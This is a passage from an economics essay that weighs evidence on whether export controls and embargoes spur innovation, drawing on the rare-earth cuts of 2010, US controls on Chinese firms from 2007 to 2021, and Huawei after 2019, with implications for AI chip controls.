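| Indian rocket engine | Russian know-how | Its own version of a Russian design | 20 years | 50 years after the first American flight | Another launch provider |
| European satellites | Free use of American parts | Parts from other suppliers | 8 years | Roughly level | More choice for buyers |
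| Chinese supercomputers | Intel Xeon chips | Chinese processors, already in development | 16 months | First for two years | Little adoption abroad |

### Failures that nobody remembers

These cases cannot show how often embargoes lead to innovation because they are subject to selection bias. People remember the successes, while laboratories rarely announce that they gave up on a project for lack of equipment.

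Suppose governments embargo 100 technologies and in ten cases the target later builds its own version. A history of only those ten cases can't show whether embargoes spur innovation, because that depends on how many of the 100 targets would have built their own version without an embargo. If fifteen would have, the embargoes prevented more innovation than they caused.

Governments also tend to impose embargoes on rivals that are making progress, and they rarely withhold supercomputers from countries with no prospect of using them. China already had the world's fastest computer when the United States refused it Xeon chips. A capable target is more likely to build a substitute, but it would also have been more likely to develop the technology without an embargo.

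When the story is told also biases it. In 2010, India had spent sixteen years developing a cryogenic engine that had just failed on its first flight. By 2014, the project had become a story of national perseverance. Writers who tell it from the later date have less reason to mention the 2010 failure, or to ask what the same engineers might otherwise have done in those twenty years.

Juhász avoids most of these problems within France, because she did not pick departments for their success. Her data include mills that went bankrupt and 28 departments that had no mechanised spinning before or after the blockade. No comparable count exists for embargoed countries. Deliberately including failures such as Soviet computing helps only a little, because that failure was large enough for the CIA to write reports about it, and smaller ones left less of a record.

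The record of protected industries is just as mixed. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász said policies to build up domestic industry coincided with spectacular growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America.

### What the successes had in common

The more successful targets already had people with relevant skills. France had cotton spinners before the blockade, and Juhász found that spinning grew more in departments with higher literacy and better access to cities and universities. Europe had satellite manufacturers, and China had years of experience designing supercomputers. India had much less experience with cryogenic engines, which probably helps explain why its project took two decades.

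Most targets also had buyers who could not easily go elsewhere. The blockade gave northern French mills such buyers by accident, while the Indian and Chinese governments paid for their own supercomputers. A protected market lets producers sell inferior goods while they learn, but it can also remove the pressure to improve, as Pseudoerasmus suggests happened in France. Only 9% of spinning machines in eastern France were automatic in 1856. By 1868, eight years after France opened its market to British textiles, 80% were.

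Embargo targets could also skip dead ends because someone else had already shown that the machine was possible and which design worked.

The Soviet Union had excellent scientists, a captive market and the world's most successful computer design to copy, but its computers still fell further behind. It lacked good component suppliers and firms with a reason to make the new machines work. In France, by contrast, new firms accounted for most of the early growth in spinning. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms absorb foreign technology far better than Soviet ones did, so the Soviet failure is a weak guide to what China can do under chip controls.

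### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The skills, buyers and models that the successful targets shared mostly help a country catch up with what others can already do, rather than advance the frontier by doing something nobody could do before. If the leader's best machine scores 100 and a follower improves from 60 to 90, the best machine in the world still scores 100. Juhász drew a similar distinction when she said that "infant-industry arguments really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

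Catching up can even slow global progress, because engineers who spend ten years reproducing an existing device are not inventing new ones. When Soviet institutes turned to copying IBM's computers, they abandoned much of their original work, some of which might have been useful elsewhere. A restriction that makes a capable country rebuild what it could have bought similarly diverts its engineers from new work, even if the rebuilding succeeds.

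Catching up can still help global progress later. A country that learns to make its own supercomputers trains engineers who may eventually produce something new, and another supplier can lower prices or make the leaders work harder. These effects take years to appear and are hard to trace to an embargo. Forty years after the blockade, France had a large cotton industry but still used less productive methods than Britain.

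The two clearest contributions to the frontier in these cases, wet flax spinning and TaihuLight's record-setting simulations, came from people who worked differently from the leaders. De Girard worked on a fibre that British mills had not yet learned to spin well by machine. TaihuLight's designers used an unusual processor, and the scientists who ran the simulations had to write new software to use it well. British linen mills could adopt de Girard's method because they also spun flax, but the techniques for TaihuLight were less useful to laboratories with other processors.

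## China's 2010 cuts in rare-earth exports

In 2010 China cut its exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many advanced industries depend on. The Soviet computer makers and French cotton spinners affected by earlier embargoes were trying to catch up with foreign rivals, but China's cuts affected leading manufacturers, including Toyota, Hitachi and General Motors, whose inventions in response could advance the technological frontier directly. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), a working paper revised in March 2026, measures the response using patents, exports and productivity in the world's 50 largest economies.

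### What rare earths do

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic, optical and chemical properties. Neodymium is used in the permanent magnets in loudspeakers and wind turbines, cerium in the catalysts that clean car exhaust, and gadolinium in medical imaging. Most products that use rare earths contain only tiny amounts, but these are hard to substitute. No other known element could replace europium in producing red in monitors. Electric cars can use motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but these motors would be about 30% heavier.

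Buyers can't easily switch suppliers either. Most rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur mixed together in ores and are so similar that separating them is slow and expensive. Many of the ores also contain radioactive thorium. China had rich deposits, low wages and lax environmental rules, and its share of world output rose from 27% in 1990 to over 90% in 2008. Over the same period, processing plants in France and Japan began to close, as did the Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source.

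### The cuts, the price spike and the WTO ruling

In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. Over the full year the quota fell by 40%, to about 30,000 tonnes, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and China halted rare-earth shipments to Japan. In 2011 China raised export taxes on some rare earths and extended the quotas to certain alloys.

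Prices rose about tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, peaking in 2011. By comparison, oil prices roughly quadrupled in the 1974 crisis. Companies with stockpiles were reluctant to sell them, and new supply came slowly. A plant in Malaysia began production in 2013, while Mountain Pass reopened, went bankrupt and resumed operations only in 2018.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. The WTO panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy, and ruled against China in 2014. China dropped the quotas in 2015 and replaced them with export licences and a tax on the resource. Manufacturers could not have known in 2010 that the restrictions would last only five years, so they had reason to prepare for a long shortage.

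### Which industries were exposed

Economic statistics do not list rare earths separately, so Alfaro and colleagues had to work out which industries used them. They started with US Geological Survey estimates, based partly on taking products apart, of how much of each element American products contained in 2010. They converted the weights of five elements into dollars and counted both the rare earths each industry bought directly and those inside the parts it bought. On this measure, $1,000 of final sales of storage batteries required $6.93 of rare earths, and $1,000 of car parts required $0.41.

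They then multiplied each element's dollar figure by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard it is to replace. An industry that needs $2 of an element scoring 80 counts as twice as exposed as one that needs $2 of an element scoring 40. Dysprosium, which goes into magnets for motors, is among the hardest to replace, and samarium is among the easiest. The scores reflect the technology of 2008, so inventions made after the cuts could not affect them.

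This measure assumes that a Japanese car-parts factory uses the same mix of rare earths as an American one. As a check, Alfaro and colleagues built two other measures from each country's own imports, one based on the spike in its import prices and the other on how much it had bought from China before 2010. Both gave similar results.

### The patent response

The economists searched a worldwide database of granted patents for the names of rare earths, their compounds and related technologies, and found about 30,000 matches. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to classify each patent from its title and abstract, by industry and by whether it made the use of rare earths more efficient or helped replace them.

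In January 2011 General Motors filed a patent for coating magnets with at least 20% less dysprosium and terbium. About a year after prices peaked, a South Korean company filed a patent for a sensor without rare-earth magnets and gave the price increase as its reason. GPT-4, which sorted the patents, also counted a less convincing example, a rubber recipe for golf balls, because the recipe relied on a neodymium catalyst. The search also misses any substitute whose patent doesn't mention rare earths.

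Alfaro and colleagues compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010, a method called difference-in-differences. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation above average in exposure had 7.4% more of these patents after the cuts. Inside China, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence that the cuts caused the surge in patents is fairly strong. Patenting in the two groups of industries followed similar paths until 2010. The estimates also control for each industry's total patenting, so a general boom in an industry such as electric cars would not produce the result. The surge disappeared after 2015, when the restrictions ended, though demand for electric cars and wind turbines remained. But General Motors filed its patent only six months after the quota cut, so at least some of the work probably began before then.

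### Exports and productivity

Exports from the more exposed industries outside China also grew faster. An additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.35 percentage points more export growth a year between 2010 and 2018, or roughly 3% more exports by 2018. The effect was largest in Japan and Europe, and too small to be statistically significant in the United States. More detailed product data show that most of the increase came from selling more goods, not from charging higher prices to cover the cost of rare earths.

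Productivity followed the same pattern. Outside China, one standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.19 percentage points faster annual growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. In China, more exposed industries fell behind less exposed ones, and the effect per unit of exposure was about four times as large as outside China. The Chinese estimate rests on far fewer observations, and the drop in Chinese labour productivity was not statistically significant. Still, cheap rare earths did not give Chinese manufacturers the advantage one might expect.

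These results all compare one industry with another, so they can't show whether total invention rose or researchers just moved between industries. Alfaro and colleagues needed a model of the world economy to estimate the overall effect.

### The model with technology fixed and free to respond

The model divides the world into China, Japan, Europe, the United States and everyone else, and the economy into 14 industries. Each industry combines rare earths with labour and with goods from other industries. Inventors create specialised inputs that make either rare earths or labour more productive, and they enter each line of work until profits just cover the cost of inventing. An industry that spends more on rare earths relative to labour therefore attracts relatively more inventions that make rare earths more productive.

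Whether a higher price raises spending on rare earths depends on how easily labour can replace them, which the elasticity of substitution measures. When the price of rare earths doubles relative to wages, an industry with an elasticity of 0.77 can't cut back much, and its spending on rare earths rises by 17% relative to its spending on labour. With an elasticity of 1.39 it cuts back so far that its relative spending falls by 24%. A shortage therefore makes rare-earth inventions more rewarding only below an elasticity of one. In the model the relationship is

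$$\frac{A_R}{A_L} \propto \left(\frac{w_R}{w_L}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(\mu-1)}{\mu-\varepsilon+\delta(\mu-1)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

where A is the number of inventions for rare earths (R) or labour (L), w is the price of each, and ε is the elasticity. The term μ, set at 6.5, measures how easily one specialised input replaces another, and δ measures whether inventors help or hinder one another. The sign of β depends on whether ε is below or above one.

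Alfaro and colleagues estimated an elasticity for each of the 12 manufacturing industries. Eight were below one, from 0.77 in transport equipment to 0.99 in machinery, and four were above one, including textiles at 1.39. Most of the heaviest users of rare earths had low elasticities. With the paper's values, β is about 0.34 for transport equipment and −0.24 for textiles, so a 10% increase in the relative price of rare earths raises the ratio of rare-earth to labour inventions by 3.3% in transport equipment and lowers it by 2.3% in textiles.

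The model represents China's policy as a tax that makes rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China. In one version, technology stays as it was in 2009, and foreign manufacturers pay more and lose customers to Chinese rivals. In the other, inventors respond, with transport equipment outside China shifting towards rare-earth inventions by 19% and textiles shifting away by 12%. Foreign manufacturers then need smaller amounts of rare earths, so China earns less from the tax.

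| Region | Change in consumption, technology fixed | Change in consumption, technology responds | Share of the change that innovation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% | 72% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% | 74% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% | 77% |
| Rest of the world | −0.080% | −0.024% | 70% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% | 75% |

Innovation removed about three-quarters of the harm to other countries, but every one of them was still slightly worse off than if China had never acted. In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Alfaro and colleagues write that technological adjustment "offsets welfare losses", which slightly overstates these results. China still came out ahead, so its policy backfired only for the industries it might have hoped to help. China's gain was too small to make up for the losses elsewhere because it produced roughly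 a tenth of the world's output.

The model also allows exports to grow faster in exposed industries than in others while the countries concerned lose overall. Exports barely changed in most industries outside China. Much of the gap came from industries with little use for rare earths, such as textiles, whose exports fell by 1.16%. Total spending on innovation outside China fell by between 0.013% and 0.029%. The model fit the data best with a negative δ, meaning that inventors get in one another's way. Alfaro and colleagues suggest this may reflect competition for scarce researchers. In the model, the cuts therefore changed the direction of innovation without increasing the amount.

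These results depend heavily on the patent data. The elasticities come from how patenting responded to prices, because no country records what its industries spend on rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues chose δ to make the model match the observed patent response, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. Some of the elasticities also vary widely with the estimation method. For food and drink, which barely use rare earths, the baseline estimate is 1.18, but other methods give 16.5 and an impossible −2.4. The estimates for transport equipment are steadier, at 0.59 to 0.77.

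The simulated shock was also much milder than the real one at its 2011 peak. The shifts in transport equipment and textiles imply that simulated rare-earth prices outside China rose by only about two-thirds relative to wages. The model also assumes that technology does not spread between countries, so it can't show whether a magnet invented in Japan later helped manufacturers elsewhere.

Alfaro and colleagues also simulated a 20% cut in the world's supply of rare earths with no export tax. Inventors everywhere responded, yet every region was worse off, including China, and exposed industries outside China did not expand relative to others. This scenario resembles a worldwide cap on computing power more than an export control.

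The model leaves out new uses of rare earths that nobody developed because the metals had become too expensive. *The Material Basis of Modern Technologies*, a study of 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015, found that more than a tenth relied on at least one of 13 rare metals, and argued that the supply of such metals can affect the speed of technological progress. Alfaro and colleagues counted patents for ways to use less of the rare earths, so their data do not include a product that an engineer abandoned in 2011.

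### Since the controls of April 2025

In April 2025 China again restricted exports, this time of several rare earths and magnets made from them, in response to new American tariffs. The innovation of the early 2010s had not ended dependence on Chinese supply. China still produced more than 91% of the world's refined rare earths in 2024 and supplied 98% of Europe's demand, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*. The study also links exposure to trade risk with weaker export performance in industries that need rare earths. This finding is a reason not to treat dependence on a single supplier as a spur to industry, though it does not directly conflict with that of Alfaro and colleagues, who measured the response to a sudden shock.

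Patents usually take years to be granted, so it is too early to measure the inventive response to the new controls the way Alfaro and colleagues measured the response to the old ones. They did rerun their model with twice the supply of rare earths, since production and use had roughly doubled by 2025. China's gain from the same export tax rose only from 0.030% to 0.034% of consumption. *The Rare-Earth Footprint of the Global Economy* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2026) later used US data for 2017 to update their estimates of which industries use rare earths.

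Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues (2026) concluded in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals*, that governments could afford to make the supply of rare earths less concentrated. Guaranteeing producers a minimum price would work as well as subsidising their plants, but would cost governments more. The cost is large relative to the rare-earth market but small in absolute terms, unlike the cost of advanced chip factories.

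### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

In a June 2025 column, *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, Alfaro and colleagues wrote that their findings were in line with warnings from Nvidia executives that chip controls had triggered a strong innovation response in China. The last slide of their March 2026 talk, *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, lists US restrictions on AI chips as an example of sanctions that may backfire.

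The same mechanism could well apply to chips, which, like rare earths, are hard to replace and come from few suppliers. But General Motors, one of the companies affected by China's cuts, improved on the best magnets available when it worked out how to coat a magnet with less dysprosium. US chip controls, by contrast, mostly restrict Chinese developers, whose methods still have to spread to the leading American developers.

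The manufacturers affected by the export cuts also had an easier problem than AI researchers facing chip restrictions. Rare earths made up a tiny part of the cost of a car, and an engineer can test a new magnet with a small amount of material, whereas AI researchers need the restricted chips for their experiments. The elasticities estimated for rare earths do not apply to compute.

In the model, the export tax made rare earths cheaper inside China, and industries there that depended on them shifted their innovation away from using less of them. By the same reasoning, if export controls leave more chips for American developers, those developers will put slightly less effort into algorithmic efficiency. The effect is probably small while demand for chips exceeds supply, but it would slow progress on efficiency among the developers closest to the frontier.

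## What US controls did to Chinese firms' research, 2007 to 2021

Chinese firms' responses to earlier US controls are a closer guide to the effect of chip controls than foreign manufacturers' responses to China's rare-earth cuts. Careful studies of two of these controls found opposite effects. Importers that lost access to goods under a 2007 rule did more research, while companies on the Entity List, which restricts particular companies rather than particular goods, filed fewer patents.

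### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters now needed a licence to sell certain products to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The products included jet engines, machine tools, lasers and telecommunications equipment. Many US firms could not tell which Chinese buyers had ties to the military and avoided doubtful sales, so civilian buyers lost supplies too.

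A draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories. After a public consultation, officials reviewed each category's military value, how much of it US firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, and dropped 18. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported some of the dropped products but none of the controlled ones.

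Suppose the share of firms that file a patent in a given year rises from 12% to 20% among importers of controlled products, and from 12% to 17.2% among importers of dropped products. Patenting was growing across China, so a difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the comparison group's 5.2-point rise from the 8-point rise among importers of controlled products. The remaining 2.8 points are the estimated effect of the rule. The 12% starting point and the 2.8-point effect are the study's real figures, and the others are illustrative.

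The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same pace without the rule. Their R&D and patenting followed similar paths before 2007, which supports this assumption. Liu and colleagues also compared firms within the same county and year, so a local boom or subsidy that reached both groups would not distort the result. But US officials had limited the rule to the products with the most military value, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to support research on those products.

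The rule reduced imports. Compared with the other group, importers of controlled products became 18.2 percentage points less likely to buy them from the United States, and the value of those purchases fell by 89.5%. Purchases from other countries did not make up for the loss, since the total value of controlled products these firms bought from all countries fell by 55.4%.

The comparison probably exaggerates these falls. A firm counted as affected if it had bought any controlled product before 2007, even a single machine it didn't need to buy again. The comparison firms had bought none, so their purchases of these products could not fall. When Liu and colleagues compared products instead of firms, imports of controlled products still fell, but half the estimates were not statistically significant even at the loosest conventional level.

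### More research, from a low starting point

The affected firms increased their R&D spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. The number of inventors named on their patents rose by 30.4%, though this is hardly separate evidence, because a firm that files more patents will usually name more inventors. Applications related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1% and all others by 41.6%, so the firms did not simply move researchers off other projects to replace the lost goods. Their sales meanwhile fell by 3.4%.

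The changes are smaller than the percentages suggest because few firms filed patents to begin with. In a typical year before the rule, about one firm in eight filed any patent, and about one in fifty filed one related to the controlled technologies.

The R&D figure also depends on how it was calculated. About two-thirds of the firms reported no R&D in a typical year before 2007, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Liu and colleagues used a formula that behaves like a logarithm but works with zeros. Under such a formula, a firm that starts spending on R&D shows a larger increase when its spending is recorded in smaller units of money. Units a thousand times smaller would raise the estimate from 49.1% to roughly 90%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

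Even the direction of the effect is less certain for R&D than for patents. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained but the rise in R&D spending was no longer significant. With another method, which needed firms with complete records and so used a much smaller sample, R&D spending rose significantly but total patents did not.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded differently from the importers. Their related patents increased by 361%, from roughly 0.02 to 0.09 per firm a year, but their R&D spending, total patents and patents in other fields did not change significantly. Alfaro and colleagues' model similarly predicted that a restriction on rare earths would change the direction of research without increasing its amount.

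The supplier result may overrepresent Chinese firms that developed good substitutes and won customers. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, seven years after the rule, so firms that had tried and failed by then may be missing from the data.

The economist Jaya Wen, who co-wrote the study, has since used it to warn more broadly that restricting technology can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions aim to stop (Blanding and Wen, 2026, *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*). The study measured R&D and patents up to 2013 and did not identify any breakthroughs. It also leaves open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

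### Firms on the Entity List

US officials presume they will deny licences to supply most organisations on the Entity List, though they judge some applications case by case. The first Chinese entry, in June 1997, was the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons. The US used the list sparingly until 2018, then added 85 Chinese entities in 2019 and 148 in 2020, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, which makes chips designed by other firms.

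*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), studied companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019. Because these companies were unusually inventive for Chinese firms, the study compared each one with a matched unlisted company in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Before the sanctions, the sanctioned companies averaged about 31 patent applications a year and the matched companies 28.

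After a company was added to the list, its patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to its match. The fall was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to more heavily cited patents. Applications to the European, US and international patent offices fell by about 16%. A second method, designed for companies added at different times, put the fall in total applications at about 24%. Both methods show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

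The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Their applications fell by about 19%, while applications from the other sanctioned companies rose by more than half. Much of that rise probably came from companies filing in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. When the analysis covered only years in which a company filed at least one patent, the second group showed no significant change.

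When a company loses American colleagues, it loses knowledge that it cannot get by buying machines. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the US, European and international systems, but to only about 6% of those granted in China. After the sanctions, the number of American inventors per patent fell at the sanctioned companies. Sanctions also hurt US firms that had worked with Chinese inventors, which patented less after sanctions reached their field, although US firms as a whole showed no significant change.

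The evidence on collaboration is incomplete because Cao and colleagues' equation has no separate term for unsanctioned Chinese companies with American partners. Those companies may have suffered too, because in 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also discouraged scientific cooperation. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer publications by Chinese researchers with US co-authors after the campaign began. Part of the decline they attribute to the Entity List may therefore come from generally worsening US-China relations.

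### Other evidence on sanctioned companies

Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025) measured R&D spending instead of patents, because companies can change their spending quickly while patents follow later. It used data from 2015 to 2022 on Chinese manufacturing and information technology companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Sanctioned companies did not change their R&D spending significantly compared with similar unsanctioned ones.

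Several earlier studies reported that sanctions raised R&D, but they measured R&D as a share of a company's assets. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6% after the sanctions. If a company keeps spending 5 million yuan on R&D while its assets shrink from 100 million to 94 million, the ratio rises from 5% to 5.3% without any extra research. The fall in assets disappeared under another method, so this is only a possible explanation for the earlier results.

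Hayakawa and Yang also found that government subsidies to sanctioned companies rose by about 23%, mainly for companies whose licences US officials refused by default. Companies reviewed case by case built up their inventories instead. Both responses could have kept research going while hiding the harm from the sanctions, since stockpiles run out and the government could have spent the subsidy money elsewhere.

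*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng 2025), a preliminary draft by three economists at Peking University, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that publicly traded companies on the Entity List increased R&D and patents. So did other Chinese companies that imported the same goods from the United States, and companies in the same industries as the listed companies' Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers' share prices rose around the announcements, presumably because investors expected them to replace American suppliers, whose shares fell. But only 46 companies were added to the list while publicly traded, a small sample for measuring something as variable as patents.

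| Study | Restriction | Firms | R&D spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | Importers of controlled products | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | Chinese suppliers of controlled products | No significant change | Related patents up 361%, total not significantly changed |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Companies added 2013–2019 | Not measured | Down 9.9% |
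| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Publicly traded companies added 2018–2022 | No significant change | Not measured |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Publicly traded companies | Up | Up |

### Why the results conflict

The 2007 rule cut importers off from certain goods, while the Entity List can cut a company off from all controlled US goods and technology at once. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in R&D either among companies that faced near-certain refusal of a licence or among those with a better chance of one. This doesn't support the plausible idea that harsher restrictions do more damage to research, but both groups were too small to rule it out.

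Lost collaboration is a better explanation. The 2007 rule mainly covered products and did not name companies, so an importer could lose access to a machine tool and still work with an American engineer. The Entity List named companies, which made them risky partners. Sanctioned companies without earlier American partners increased their patenting, much as importers had after 2007. The two main studies may therefore be measuring different losses. Losing access to goods seems to have led firms to do more of their own research, while the loss of American collaborators made that research harder.

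The studies conflict much less over suppliers. Liu and colleagues found a rise in suppliers' related patents, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng found more research in suppliers' industries. Cao and colleagues traced citations between fields of technology rather than sales between companies. Patenting rose in the fields that sanctioned fields draw on and fell in the fields that draw on sanctioned ones. This is what one would expect if sanctions give domestic suppliers new customers while everyone further down the chain loses useful technology. Chinese companies in the sanctioned fields that were not on the list also patented about 7% less.

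Distance from the frontier also matters, but it can't explain the conflict. Cao and colleagues found that sanctions hardly affected total patenting at companies with the largest patent stocks in their industry, and did less damage in sectors closer to the American level. Similarly, firms that had patented before the 2007 rule responded more strongly to it than firms that had not. But the importers affected by the 2007 rule did better than the companies sanctioned in the late 2010s, even though few of the importers had filed any patents.

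Inflated patent counts may also explain the 2007 result. Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications for much of this period, and some firms filed low-value patents to collect the money. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a type of patent that Chinese examiners check less strictly, whereas Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents.

The gap that Liu and colleagues found could come from a patenting boom in particular industries, but not from a subsidy open to everyone, because firms in the comparison group could claim it too. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that between 2007 and 2011, telecommunications and computer firms were especially inclined to file strategic patents, which serve more to gain an edge over rivals than to protect an invention. The controlled products include computers and telecommunications equipment, while the dropped ones are mostly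 machinery and measuring instruments.

Two checks suggest that the boom does not explain all of the rise. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise when they counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. The rise also remained when they allowed each industry its own trend in the sample of closely matched firms. The 41.3% is probably inflated, but some increase in real invention is likely.

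Tariffs may have added to the decline that Cao and colleagues measured, since most of the companies they studied faced the Entity List and the US–China trade war at the same time. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* that a 10-point rise in US tariffs cut patent filings by 10.88% and R&D spending by 9.51% among publicly traded Chinese companies. Cao and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year, which removes the average effect of tariffs on a sector but not the extra effect on a sanctioned company that exported more to the United States than its match.

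Liu and colleagues also followed firms for longer, six years after the 2007 rule, while many of the companies in the World Bank study were added to the Entity List only in 2018 or 2019. Those companies' patenting might recover later as new suppliers and partners replace the old ones. But the importers affected by the 2007 rule increased R&D within two years, so a slow recovery by the sanctioned companies would still differ from that response.

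### What patents can't show about the frontier

A patent is evidence that an invention is new, but not that it is better than what already exists. Since 2008 Chinese law has required inventions to be new worldwide. A Chinese machine tool can meet that test with a new arrangement of parts and still be less precise than the American tool it replaces. The 65.1% rise in related patents could therefore reflect inventions that helped Chinese factories catch up but gave foreign engineers nothing to learn.

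Patents that companies file abroad are a slightly better measure of frontier research, because a company rarely pays for foreign protection unless it expects the invention to be valuable there. Cao and colleagues found that sanctions reduced these patents more than total patents. This measure is also imperfect, since a company that can no longer sell in the United States has less reason to patent there, however good its inventions are.

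Ma and colleagues compared the technical terms in Chinese and US patent summaries and found that a 10-point tariff rise made Chinese patents 2.58% less similar to US patents from the previous five years. The drop was largest in comparisons with the leading US patent holders in each field. DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, for example, shifted research from hobby drones for American consumers to drones for farms. Such a shift could produce inventions that American firms had neglected, or it could mean that Chinese firms were giving up on the most advanced problems, and the similarity scores don't show which.

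As with the rare-earth data, comparisons between firms can't show whether total research increased. If an importer of controlled products hires an inventor away from a firm in the comparison group, one group gains an inventor and the other loses one, so the measured gap grows by two although China has no more inventors than before. Liu and colleagues found a large rise in named inventors but did not establish where the additional inventors came from.

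None of these studies followed a Chinese invention to a foreign company that used it, so they don't show whether the research reached the frontier. Citations could help trace that path, but Cao and colleagues did not use them this way. They note that US papers are less likely to cite Chinese research than similar work from other countries, so even a careful citation count might miss some of what spread.

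Patents are a particularly poor measure of progress in AI training methods, because developers often publish these methods in papers, build them into models that anyone can download, or keep them secret. A method that every leading laboratory has adopted may never be patented, and a company may hold hundreds of patents on techniques that nobody else uses.

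## Huawei after it was cut off in 2019

Huawei makes phones, telecommunications equipment and AI chips, and it is probably the best-known company on the Entity List. People who think US controls backfire often cite Huawei. Engineers can take its products apart and compare them with the best on sale, which gives better evidence about the frontier than counting patents does.

### How the United States cut off Huawei's suppliers

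On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. The Federal Register notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cited a criminal indictment of Huawei and argued that the company would otherwise use the affiliates to get around the restriction. Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Chinese buyers lost little, because China blocks Google's services, but few Europeans wanted a phone without Google's app store.

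The listing covered American goods and foreign goods whose American content exceeded a set share, which left a large gap. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, used the foundry TSMC to make its best designs, and chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan were mostly not covered.

In May 2020 the department closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The United States already had such a rule for certain sensitive goods. The new version (Federal Register, 2020) required a seller to get a US licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei had designed it, the factory relied on American technology to make it, and the seller knew it was going to Huawei. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so the company could no longer fill Huawei's orders without a licence. Foundries could still deliver chips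 they had started before 15 May, but only until 14 September.

Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until August, when the department stopped that too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to foreign-made chips destined for anything Huawei produced, bought or ordered. The department later licensed some sales, including older 4G phone chips from the American company Qualcomm.

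### What the cutoff cost

The 2019 listing alone did limited damage. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said it had cost the company $12 billion in expected revenue that year, as Barrett (2020) reported in *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*. Revenue still grew by 19% in 2019 and peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020. It fell by 29% in 2021, the first full year without chips from TSMC.

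The table uses figures from Huawei (2020), Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and Huawei (2026).

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | R&D spending (billion yuan) | R&D as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 21.8% |

Huawei shipped 240 million smartphones in 2019. Outside estimates for 2021 are around 35 million, though part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020. Sales have since recovered, mostly in China. Huawei's phone shipments grew by 19.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and its share of the Chinese market reached 22.6%, according to the Bulgarian news report *„Хуауей“ представи серията смартфони Mate 90 с нови чипове Kirin* (24 часа, 2026). China provided about 70% of the company's revenue in 2025 (IEEE ComSoc, *Huawei FY2025*).

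Most of the jump in Huawei's R&D as a share of revenue came from the fall in revenue, so the ratio exaggerates the company's response to the sanctions. R&D spending itself rose by 8% between 2019 and 2021. Hayakawa and Yang raised a similar doubt about studies that divide R&D by a company's assets.

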